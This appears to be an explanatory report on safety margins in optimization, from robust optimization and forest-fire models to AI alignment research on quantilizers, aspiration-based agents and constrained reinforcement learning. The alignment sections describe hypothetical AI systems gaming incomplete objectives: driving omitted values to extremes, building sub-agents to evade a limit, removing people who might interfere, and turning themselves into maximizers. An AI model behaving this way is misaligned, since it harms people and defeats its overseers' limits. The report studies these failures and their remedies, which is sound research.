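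Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed another compromise in 2004, the *budget of uncertainty*. The designer chooses a number Γ, and the plan must stay within the limit even if any Γ of the coefficients take their worst values and the rest are as listed. The margin is the largest total of δⱼ|xⱼ| over any Γ coefficients. Setting Γ to zero gives the ordinary problem, and setting it to the number of uncertain coefficients gives full worst-case protection. With 100 coefficients and independent, symmetric errors, a Γ of about 24 keeps the chance of violation near 1 percent.

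| What the workshop's optimizer allows for | Plan (x, y) | Earnings | Unused safety allowance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | (5, 5) | 25 | 0 |
| Either product 10% worse than listed, but not both (Γ = 1) | (4.17, 5.83) | 24.17 | 0.83 |
| Normal errors of 5%, with a 1% chance of violation | (3.85, 6.15) | 23.85 | 1.15 |
| Both products 10% worse than listed | (3.64, 6.36) | 23.64 | 1.36 |

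These margins are larger than unplanned ones for the same earnings. The manager who drew plans at random and stopped at the first one earning at least 24 would earn 24.33 on average and leave 0.33 units of the allowance unused. An optimizer aiming for a margin could earn the same amount and leave 0.67 units unused. As with the workshop's stoppage costs, the optimizer keeps a margin when its model includes a reason to.

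The uncertainty set is hard to choose. A robust plan still runs up to a boundary, which is now the worst case in the set. If both products cause 10 percent more exposure than listed, the workshop's most cautious plan reaches the cap of 15 exactly, and at 12 percent it goes over. Ben-Tal and colleagues explicitly assume that the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences only when the data fall within the set. They point out that engineers designing a railroad bridge usually make its bars 30 to 50 percent thicker to cover modeling errors and rare conditions, and that a larger set would have the same effect. But someone still has to decide to enlarge the set, and no set protects against a hazard that the model leaves out. The problem of omitted hazards became a central concern in AI alignment theory.

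A chance constraint requires even more information, because the designer must know how likely each error is. According to Ben-Tal and colleagues, estimating a general distribution over many quantities usually takes more observations than anyone can realistically collect. They also question what a probability means to someone who faces the risk only once. A regular lottery player can rely on averages over hundreds of draws, but each person has only one pension. The vessel involves both kinds of risk. Its temperature fluctuates all day, so a 1 percent target amounts to about 14 minutes a day over the limit. Its true limit, however, is fixed. If 1 percent of such vessels have a true limit 3 °C lower than assumed, most vessels are fine, but those few spend most of every day above their limit.

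### Firebreaks where the optimizer expects fires

An optimizer that plans for some dangers can leave a system more exposed to others. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 paper describes a structure of thin bars designed to be as rigid as possible under one specified load. Under a stray load one-hundredth the size, its compliance, a measure of how much it gives way, was 17 times larger. A version that allowed for stray loads was only about 0.2 percent less rigid under the specified load.

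In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Carlson and the control theorist Doyle argue that this pattern is common in engineered and biological systems. They introduced the idea in 1999 and illustrate it with a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one square. If that square holds a tree, the fire spreads to every tree connected to it through neighboring squares. The yield is the average share of squares that still hold trees afterward.

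If the forester plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until about 59 percent of the squares are full. Around that density, separate clusters of trees join into one that spans the forest, and a single spark can burn most of it. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle's program planted trees one at a time, each where it would raise the expected yield most, and reached yields above 0.9. The empty squares formed firebreaks. The program left many around small patches of trees where sparks were common, but few where sparks were rare.

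This forest usually has small fires, but it is fragile in two ways. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through to the next patch, and if sparks start landing where they used to be rare, they hit the largest patches. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002), the best patch area in two dimensions is proportional to 1/p^(2/3), where p is how often sparks land there. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches should be 100 times larger, so if the sparks move there, each fire burns 100 times as much forest. Random planting gives poor yields, but its average losses are the same wherever the sparks land.

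Firebreaks are safety margins, and the program put them where its data showed danger. A forester who cut them at even intervals out of habit would waste some land in normal years but lose less if the pattern of sparks changed. Carlson and Doyle note that designers can protect against flaws and extra sparks by giving up some yield, and that engineers commonly "back off from the peak yield".

Newman and colleagues argued that the disasters in this model come from its objective. The forester maximizes the average harvest, so losing the whole forest once is no worse than losing 1 percent of it a hundred times. They replaced this with an objective that penalizes large losses more heavily, (1 − s)^α/α, where s is the share of the forest that burns. An α of 1 gives the original objective, and lower values make the forester more averse to large losses. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average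 yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900 with α at −3, and to 0.888 with α at −5. The new designs eliminated losses of the whole forest. Newman and colleagues conjectured that these designs would also perform better with faulty firebreaks and changed sparks, but warned that caution could reduce the yield more in other models.

Other criticisms concern how well the model explains real data. Carlson and Doyle wanted to explain why the sizes of many disasters follow a power law, in which the frequency of events falls by a fixed factor each time their size is multiplied by ten. Newman and colleagues calculated that under the model, fires above a given size should become about 32 times rarer with each tenfold increase in that size, but in real forests they become only about 3 times rarer. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle had to assume three other power laws to derive this one.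 *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes a mathematically similar model of biological extinction in which nobody designs anything, so a power law is weak evidence of optimization. Many real systems also have no single designer, and *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces the forester with self-interested planters who decide independently.

These criticisms weaken the explanation of power laws more than the point about fragility. Carlson and Doyle called the power laws the least important feature of their model, and said the model was at best remotely connected with forest management. Their evidence for fragility in real systems consists of examples such as power grids, where a small fault can set off a very expensive blackout, but these examples do not show how often optimization causes the fragility.

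### Selecting the best-looking option

In the vessel example, the stated limit was too high by bad luck. Choosing among options can also make such errors likely. Suppose a company has ten vessels, each with a true limit of 97 °C. Engineers estimate each limit separately, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 °C. The company wants the vessel it can run hottest, so it picks the one with the highest estimated limit. On average, that estimate will be 100.1 °C, so the company ends up with almost exactly the error at the start of this section, even though none of the engineers is biased.

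James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their figures for options that are all equally good. The best-looking of three options falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of ten by 1.54. For the vessels, these shortfalls are 1.7 °C and 3.1 °C. The expected error grows as more vessels are compared, reaching about 4 °C with 30.

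The proof compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, which is right on average. The best option's true value is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. So, on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value.

The effect is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one is easier to identify. If three vessels have true limits of 95, 97 and 99 °C, for example, the expected error falls from 1.7 °C to about 1.1 °C, using the figures in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper had put the effect in this case at less than half that, because of a simulation error. Shared errors also weaken the effect. If all the estimates come from one faulty curve, as with the steel at Anacortes, choosing among them adds little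 bias, but every estimate is wrong in the same direction.

The same thing happens when an optimizer compares plans by profit and rejects those that look too dangerous. Rejecting a plan because its danger was overestimated loses the company some profit. But the optimizer is more likely to choose a plan whose danger was underestimated, because the plan seems to leave room for more risk, and to use that room. The plans it chooses therefore tend to be more dangerous than they look. A safety margin based on the typical error of one estimate may be too small for a plan chosen from thousands.

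Marks (2013) points out in *The Satisficer's Curse* that satisficers, who choose an option because its estimate passes a threshold, also overvalue their choices on average. If a manager takes the first vessel with an estimated limit of at least 98 °C, that estimate will be too high by about 2.3 °C on average, compared with 3.1 °C if the manager picks the highest estimate of ten. The satisficer's error depends on the threshold, so it doesn't grow with the number of vessels available unless the manager raises the threshold in response.

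Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what people knew beforehand. Suppose experience shows that the true limits of such vessels average 97 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. An estimate with a standard deviation of 2 °C then gets a weight of 1²/(1² + 2²) = 0.2, so an estimate of 100.1 °C becomes 97 + 0.2 × 3.1 ≈ 97.6 °C. Statisticians are still developing corrections of this kind. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies one to A/B tests, in which companies try changes on random groups of users and launch the ones that seem to work best. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines the problem in refugee matching.

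Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities are supposed to come from. A company can run thousands of A/B tests and learn how large real effects usually are, but it may never learn the true limits of enough vessels. His alternative, *robust satisficing*, does without probabilities. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the option that can withstand the largest error and still deliver it. For a single option, the measure is

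(estimated value − minimum acceptable value) / size of a typical error.

Suppose the minimum is 20. A plan with estimated earnings of 25 and a typical error of 5 scores 1, while a plan with estimated earnings of 22 and a typical error of 1 scores 2. The second plan is therefore the better choice, despite its lower estimated earnings.

A similar rule for the vessel would be to meet the production quota and keep the temperature as far below the limit as possible. With a quota of 85 units, the controller would average 94 °C, the same as the operator. Because its temperature varies less, it would exceed the true limit of 97 °C only 0.13 percent of the time, compared with the operator's 7 percent, even if nobody knew the limit was wrong. But if management raised the quota to 94.2 units, the same rule would return the vessel to 97.67 °C.

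## From 2011: AI alignment theory on extreme solutions and milder optimizers

Robust optimization cannot protect against hazards that its model leaves out. Such hazards are a central problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

Suppose the workshop has 12 units of staff time instead of 10, and the staff have always spent 2 of them checking the ventilation. Nobody has listed the checks as a requirement. A planning program given all 12 units and a solvent cap of 15 would choose (3, 9) instead of (5, 5). Earnings would rise from 25 to 27 and exposure would stay at 15, but nobody would check the ventilation.

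This plan puts two quantities at an extreme. Solvent exposure is at its cap, as usual for the best corner of a linear program. This is harmless if the cap is right, but a back-off would help if the cap might be wrong. Time for ventilation checks is at zero because a limit is missing, and it stays at zero even if the exposure cap is lowered to 14, where the best plan is (2, 10). Somebody has to notice the omission and then add a limit or change the objective. A list of shadow prices like the one at the Bratislava refinery would not help, since it covers only the limits already written down.

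In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that when an AI system's objective depends on only some of the variables, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." He was responding to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which treated fears of an AI takeover as part of a mythology about computers. The qualifier "often" is needed because some unconstrained variables have no effect on the objective. Repainting the workshop's walls, for example, would not raise earnings, so nothing pushes their color to an extreme. The ventilation checks disappear because they compete with production for staff time.

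### Edge instantiation

Around 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a stronger version of this worry. *Edge instantiation*, on Arbital, a website he helped create, presents the hypothesis that for most goals people might give a very capable AI system, whether written down or taught, the highest-scoring solution will be a strange extreme that nobody had in mind, and simple corrections will lead to another.

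In one example, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill space with molecule-sized smiley faces. The objective depends only on the number of faces, not their size, and smaller faces leave room for more. Size falls to its minimum for the same reason the ventilation checks do.

In another example, an agent must fill a cauldron, and its objective rises with the amount of water, so it floods the building. The designer then forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which flood the building again. Arbital calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. The workshop could have a mild form of it. If the manager adds a rule about ventilation checks, the program may next take time from cleaning, which is also not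 on any list.

Arbital also warns that tests on a weak system may mislead. A system with few options might make people smile only in ordinary ways, then find extreme ways once it becomes more capable. This resembles an informal safety margin that lasts only until someone searches for more options.

The examples are thought experiments that depend on premises Arbital states. One premise is that human values are too complex to write down completely. If they were simple enough, the highest-scoring solution would be the one people wanted. Another is that a system does not pursue what people meant unless somebody builds it to. Whether present AI systems maximize anything in this sense is a separate question.

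### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the worry about omissions into a theorem. Their model has a human and a robot, and it makes these assumptions:

- The human cares about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L. The human's utility, U(s), rises with each of them.
- Resources are limited. The robot can reach only states with C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Lowering any attribute therefore frees resources for the others.
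- Each attribute has a floor, below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's objective covers only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. Given enough time, the robot pushes this objective as high as it can go.

Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher.

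A floor may be tolerable, so the main theorem gives a condition under which the outcome must be terrible. For every level u, the set of reachable states with utility of at least u must be *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if the world is pushed far enough in any direction, the resulting state is either impossible or undesirable. When this condition holds, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually lowers utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. When it fails, at least one incomplete objective need not end this way.

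A two-attribute example shows what each assumption contributes. Let p be production and m be upkeep, with p + m ≤ 10 and both starting at 5. The robot's objective is p alone, so it lowers upkeep to its floor and puts everything into production. Negative upkeep means equipment is deteriorating. The table compares two possible utility functions. With U = −2⁻ᵖ − 2⁻ᵐ, the harm from a shortage doubles with each unit lost. With U = 2p + m, a unit of production is always worth two units of upkeep.

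| Floor of upkeep | Final state (p, m) | −2⁻ᵖ − 2⁻ᵐ | 2p + m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (starting point) | (5, 5) | −0.06 | 15 |
| 0 | (10, 0) | −1.00 | 20 |
| −5 | (15, −5) | −32 | 25 |
| −10 | (20, −10) | −1,024 | 30 |

The robot behaves the same way in both cases. In the first, the human's losses grow without limit as the floor drops. In the second, trading upkeep for production remains worthwhile however far it goes, so the compactness condition fails. The incomplete objective serves the human well in that case.

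The result depends on the assumption of a shared budget. Because of it, the robot lowers the omitted attributes to their minimum values, and the shape of the utility function then determines how much harm this does. The robot would have no reason to lower an omitted attribute that used no resources needed for production. Real organizations also find improvements that help with several things at once, which the model allows only while some resources are unused. A safety margin fits the model when keeping it reduces output, which is true of most of the margins in this report.

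The theorem concerns the end of the process, and utility may rise first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that ranks content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total utility of 16, and the objective covers only revenue and engagement. If the system raises those two equally while lowering the other two equally, utility climbs to its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5, and anyone who checked only during this climb would conclude that the objective was good. Utility then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

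The philosophy paper *Against proxy* argues that two other conditions describe this kind of failure better than compactness. An objective can also fail without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies objectives that give a little credit for a useful intermediate step. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then wait a very long time before it can earn more. Staying at the intermediate step earns M/20 each period. If the wait lasts 100 periods, pursuing the real goal earns only about M/100 per period, so the best policy is to stay at the intermediate step forever.

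### Slowing the robot down

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. One is to have the robot keep every attribute omitted from its objective at its present level, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. They expect this to remain difficult because the robot would have to control its effects on a large and mostly unknown set of attributes.

The other remedy is to let the human change the objective as the robot works. If the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, this guarantees nothing, and the only safe choice is to switch the robot off at once. But if the robot never wastes resources, the human can base the objective on the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources and revise it later. This guarantees improvement if the robot does not change the world too fast for people to react.

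In the two-attribute case with the doubling harm, suppose production starts at 2 and upkeep at 8, and the robot moves one unit a day from upkeep to production. A human who checks every day stops it at (5, 5), and utility rises from −0.25 to −0.06. A human who checks once a week finds it at (9, 1), where utility is −0.50, worse than at the start. The robot had the same objective both times, so speed alone can cause harm when the margin disappears between reviews.

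### Problems with aiming for enough

Asking an agent for less may not prevent extreme solutions. Suppose the cauldron's designer gives the agent a score of 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 for anything less. Arbital points out that an agent maximizing its expected score could still gain by raising the chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, perhaps by building more agents to refill the cauldron in case of a leak.

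*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* finds a similar problem with exact targets. Suppose an AI system should make 15 widgets and loses points for the squared distance from 15. If v is the number it makes, its expected score is

E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Ordinary production can bring the second term to zero. The first term still rewards the system for making output less variable, however steady it already is. Control engineers reduce variation all the time, which is harmless when the controller can only move a valve. The post is about a system with many more options, such as building excess capacity, taking over its suppliers or removing people who might interfere.

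Both of these agents are still maximizers, because each looks for the highest expected score under an objective with a ceiling. A satisficer in Simon's sense accepts any option that is good enough. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that even this is not safe if the agent can rewrite itself. For a given utility U,

E[U if a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U if a satisficer of U exists],

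unless others punish the agent for being a maximizer. A satisficer that needs a certain expected utility can therefore reach it by turning into a maximizer, and this may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

A commenter's example shows that the change can even be necessary. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips. On a game show, she wins 8 if a coin lands badly. If it lands well, she can take 9 or turn them down for a guaranteed 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. Becoming a maximizer would lead her to turn down the 9 for the 10, raising her expected total to the required (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

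Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no incentive to change. They are right, and so Armstrong shows only that a satisficer may have no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer, which is a weaker claim than the title suggests. Whether it becomes one depends on which acceptable option comes up first, the same gap Simon admitted in his own theory.

The discussion also showed that "enough" was ambiguous. An agent that needs an expected 9 paperclips would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. An agent that stops counting at 9 would reject that gamble, but Armstrong replied that such an agent is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function.

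A satisficer can end up with an extreme plan without being rewritten. Arbital notes that one optimizing step anywhere in its reasoning may be enough, such as a subroutine that suggests plans while trying to save disk space. The same can happen to people. A manager who would be happy to earn 20 could buy planning software and accept its first suggestion, (5, 5), which uses up the entire solvent allowance. A satisficer's margin comes from the way it searches, so delegating the search to an optimizer removes the margin even if the aspiration never rises.

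### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*, a design that gets its safety margin from human behavior. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as how often people take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how common each action was. With q = 1 it copies people, and as q shrinks it approaches the best action that people ever take.

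Taylor's guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest by 1/q so that the probabilities sum to 1. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the cost of an action, which may be completely unknown. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

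Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the human level. If people make a harmful error 0.13 percent of the time and q is 0.1, the quantilizer makes one at most 1.3 percent of the time.

For the heated vessel, that error rate is the share of time that the operator runs it above 100 °C. Suppose a program sets the temperature once an hour. The program uses the operator's past temperatures as its base distribution, with an average of 94 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and ranks them by throughput.

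| q | Average (°C) | Time above 100 °C | Time above 97 °C | Throughput |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (copies the operator) | 94 | 0.13% | 7% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 95.6 | 0.27% | 13% | 89 |
| 0.1 | 97.5 | 1.3% | 67% | 93.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.3 | 13% | 100% | 98.3 |

With q at 0.1, the quantilizer violates the 100 °C limit exactly as often as the bound allows, because hotter settings produce more and so all the operator's violations fall in the top tenth by throughput. If danger were unrelated to throughput, the quantilizer would violate the limit no more often than the operator.

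Unlike back-offs and uncertainty sets, the guarantee does not require anyone to know where the true limit is. But a quantilizer multiplies whatever rate of harm the base distribution already contains, so it is most useful when people almost never do the harmful thing. If harm really begins at 97 °C, the quantilizer with q at 0.1 raises the operator's rate of harm from 7 percent to 67 percent, which is only slightly lower than the rate for the precise controller with an ordinary back-off.

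According to a comment on *Explained simply*, an introduction to the idea, the most important part of Taylor's paper is a proof that this is the best possible guarantee if we know only that people's average cost is bounded. The comment compares quantilizers with a common method of training language models on human feedback, which penalizes a model for moving too far from its starting behavior.

### When the quantilizer's guarantee weakens

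In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) extended and tested the theory. The guarantee requires a limit on how good the effects left out of the objective can be. If these effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, the large benefits of some human actions can offset the large harms of others in the average, and the quantilizer might pick only the harmful actions. Copying people is then the only strategy with any guarantee.

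The tests used three simulated tasks with flawed objectives. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel. Agents trained to maximize the flawed objectives scored well on them and badly on the real aims, and the quantilizers beat them in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of people at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and playing pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. Learning from a few hundred or thousand recorded attempts adds errors that the theory doesn't account for.

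A more basic weakness is that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, a finding by Taylor that MIRI reports. Suppose an accident takes three unusual adjustments in a row, and operators make each one independently 1 percent of the time, so they cause the accident once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each adjustment separately with q at 0.1 may make each one 10 times as often, or 10 percent of the time. It would then cause the accident once in a thousand attempts, which is 1,000 times as often as the operators do.

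Choosing a whole plan at once would restore the original bound, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of situations. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient method for multi-step decisions, under an assumption about the independence of costs. That assumption seems least reliable where accidents result from several small departures that are harmless on their own, which Rasmussen thought was often the case.

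Retraining can also erode the margin. Suppose a plant replaces its operators with a quantilizer and later uses the quantilizer's records as the new base distribution. The top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth, so the second version behaves as the last row of the table describes, even though q is still 0.1. A base distribution built from human records can also deteriorate if the people's behavior drifts.

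MIRI suggests that quantilizers may avoid Armstrong's problem, because people rarely do anything as bizarre as handing decisions to a maximizer. But in some workplaces, such as refineries, switching on an optimizer is routine, so a base distribution drawn from their records would include it. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a comment by a proponent of risk-averse AI on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group. The risk-averse alternative values each further gain less than the one before, so it can still be a maximizer.

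### Aspiration-based agents

The SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research helped to start, designs agents that do not maximize at all. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose goal is a set of acceptable results, called the *aspiration set*. For example, a shopper might want to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent tries to bring the expected totals into this set and gets no reward for going further.

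The agent needs a model of its environment and repeats roughly these steps:

1. Calculate which expected totals are still achievable from the present situation, and after each possible action.
2. Choose a candidate action freely, perhaps for its safety.
3. If that action alone would take the expected result outside the aspiration set, choose other actions that pull in the opposite direction.
4. Pick among these at random, with probabilities that keep the expected result inside the set and make the free choice as likely as possible.
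5. Observe what happens and work out a new aspiration for the remaining steps.

Dima and colleagues prove that the method meets any achievable aspiration if the model is right and the agent can never return to an earlier state. Their agent can also be milder than a satisficer, because even if the aspiration set at first includes the highest achievable result, the sets for later steps may shrink and exclude it.

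The margin comes from the aspiration set and the rule for the free choice in step 2. Dima and colleagues suggest several safety rules, including one that avoids situations from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable and another that favors actions similar to those of a default policy learned from people. They advise against maximizing or minimizing any of these measures, since that could bring back the extremes they want to avoid. Choosing at random among adequate actions is also a precaution, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

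An agent that aims for an expected result can still reach it by mixing safe and dangerous settings. Suppose the agent aspires to an average throughput of 85 units from the vessel. It freely chooses a setting that gives 80 units at 92 °C and balances it with one that gives 95 units at 98 °C. Using the first two-thirds of the time and the second one-third gives an average of exactly 85. If harm begins at 97 °C, the agent does harm a third of the time, while the operator who makes the same 85 units does harm 7 percent of the time. Dima and colleagues propose favoring actions that keep the variation small, which would help here, but too strong a preference for low variation would recreate the problem with exact targets. The designer could also limit the probability of exceeding 97 °C, but only if someone knew that harm begins there.

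The project's own account, *Aspiration-based designs*, describes the work as exploratory and without clear conclusions. The approach requires programmers to write the decision procedure by hand, which excludes systems consisting of a single large neural network. A footnote places outside the project's scope any rule against causing other agents to maximize. Armstrong's problem therefore remains, because an aspiration-based agent could meet its target by hiring an optimizer, unless its safety rules happened to prevent this.

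### Competition from stronger optimizers

Each of these designs gives up some performance. If a rival plant holds its vessel exactly at 100 °C and makes 100 units, a plant using a quantilizer with q at 0.1 makes 93.8. Lowering q to 0.01 recovers 4.5 of the 6.2 lost units but multiplies the time above the stated limit by ten. The owner of an aspiration-based agent could raise its target, as Simon's satisficers do when better options appear. The supervisor of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot could let it run longer between reviews. None of these changes requires a new design, and the theoretical guarantees are derived for given values of q, the target and the review interval.

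The pressure is weaker where mistakes are expensive to the owner. An owner who loses a month of production whenever a plant's vessel overheats may prefer a larger q even if no rule requires it. Where other people bear the losses, someone outside the company would have to set q, much as governments set speed limits. But q would be much harder for an inspector to verify than a car's speed if the system learned its behavior, especially while researchers are still working out how to train such a system.

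## 2017 to today: How close trained agents come to a stated safety limit

Most research on safe agents lets the agent maximize within a set limit instead of building a milder optimizer. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, published by Joshua Achiam and colleagues in 2017, presents a way to train neural networks like this, and researchers still compare newer methods with it. Many of these studies report how much of its safety allowance each trained agent used, which is direct evidence of how close to a limit AI systems settle.

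### Rewards, costs and a budget

Nearly all of this work uses the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward and a cost. Its *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. If J_r(π) is the policy's expected total reward, J_c(π) its expected total cost and d the budget, the problem is:

- maximize J_r(π)
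- subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The theory usually gives later rewards and costs less weight than earlier ones, but benchmarks mostly report unweighted totals for an episode, which is one attempt at the task.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such training methods on eight simulated tasks. In one task, Point Goal, a ball rolls around a walled arena to reach goals. Whenever it enters a hazard zone, it incurs a cost that rises the deeper it goes. Each 1,000-step episode has a cost budget of 25.

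The budget is also 25 in the other seven tasks, although their costs measure different things, such as a humanoid robot exceeding a speed limit or a six-legged robot putting the wrong feet on the floor. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 25 for nearly all its methods, and *SGPC* (2026) uses it by default but also tests 15 and 5. The number is a convention and doesn't mark the point where harm begins. These benchmarks can therefore measure sharpness, but not how large an error an agent could make before doing damage.

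### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common training method turns the limit into a price. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)].

The agent incurs a penalty of λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current penalty and adjusting the penalty. The penalty rises while the cost is over budget and falls while the cost is under budget, but the penalty never drops below zero.

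Suppose an agent that accepts a cost of c earns a reward of 2c − c²/100. Without a limit, it would accept a cost of 100. With a budget of 25, it can earn at most 43.75. In each round of training, the cost moves by 10 times the net gain from one more unit of cost. Then λ rises by 0.02 for each unit over budget or falls by 0.02 for each unit under it. The cost and λ both start at zero.

| Round | Cost | Penalty λ |
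| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 50.8 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 25.5 | 2.19 |
| 11 | 12.9 | 1.60 |
| 18 | 30.6 | 1.48 |
| 40 | about 25 | about 1.5 |

While there is unused budget, the penalty keeps falling until the agent benefits from accepting more cost, which uses up the budget. Under the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the process can settle with budget left over only if the penalty has reached zero and more cost still would not increase the agent's reward. Here the penalty settles at 1.5, the shadow price of the budget.

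The cost overshoots the budget because the penalty responds only to violations that have already happened. The cost reaches twice the budget before the penalty is high enough to bring it down. The penalty then keeps rising until the cost is under budget, which makes the agent too cautious for a while. The agent is over budget in 13 of the first 20 rounds.

Real training can look similar. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a method of this type on a small artificial problem with three limits. About two-thirds of the policies it produced during training violated at least one limit, though the worst violation was only 4 to 6 percent of the required value. One remedy is to adjust the penalty with a PID controller, a tool from process control that reacts to the size and trend of an error as well as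 its accumulated total. Tomilin and colleagues found that this reduced violations during training on every task that had any.

### Why the best policy spends the whole budget

Fan and colleagues' theorem from the first section is that the best policy uses the whole budget when the limit rules out every policy that would otherwise be best. It follows from the link between CMDPs and linear programming. Each policy can be described by the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Its reward and cost are weighted sums of these shares, and any weighted average of two policies' shares can be achieved by a single policy.

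1. Suppose policy A is the best one within the budget and costs less than d.
2. Let B be a best policy without the limit, so B costs more than d. B must also earn more than A. Otherwise A would itself be a best policy without the limit, and A is within the budget.
3. Mix the two, giving B a weight of m. The mixture stays within the budget as long as m is at most (d − cost of A)/(cost of B − cost of A), which is greater than zero.
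4. The mixture earns more than A, so A was not the best policy within the budget after all. The best policy must therefore cost exactly d.

The *CRAX* results for Point Goal illustrate the third step. An agent trained to count cost as negative reward earned a reward of 27.1 at a cost of 10.2, and an agent trained without a limit earned 36.6 at a cost of 100.4. Using the second agent in 16.4 percent of episodes and the first in the rest would give an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 28.7.

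The theorem describes the best possible policy, but a neural network may be unable to represent it, and training may stop at a worse one. The limit also has to restrict what the agent does. In two of the eight *CRAX* tasks, even the agent trained without a limit stayed under 25.

### Pushing a safe agent toward the limit

Fan and colleagues designed a training method around the theorem. Each update has two parts:

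update = g_r⊥ − ηδ × g_c/‖g_c‖.

Here g_c is the direction that raises cost fastest, and δ is the cost minus the budget. The first part, g_r⊥, is the direction that raises reward fastest without changing cost. The second part moves the cost toward the budget in proportion to the gap, and η sets its strength. It lowers the cost of an agent over budget and raises the cost of one under budget.

The second part raises cost even when doing so adds no reward, whereas the Lagrangian method only lowers the penalty on cost. Fan and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the cost converges to the budget from above or below, and their proof doesn't assume that the limit is binding. In a task where the best policy is well inside the limit, the method would therefore treat the limit as a target and use up the remaining budget for no benefit.

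Only two methods, CRPO and ESPO, stayed well inside the limit in the navigation experiment, which used a task similar to Point Goal. CRPO takes a step that improves reward when the agent is within budget and a step that reduces cost when it is not. ESPO chooses each step according to how much the directions of higher reward and higher cost conflict. Neither method adjusts its steps to how much budget is left, so an agent can stop improving with plenty of it unused.

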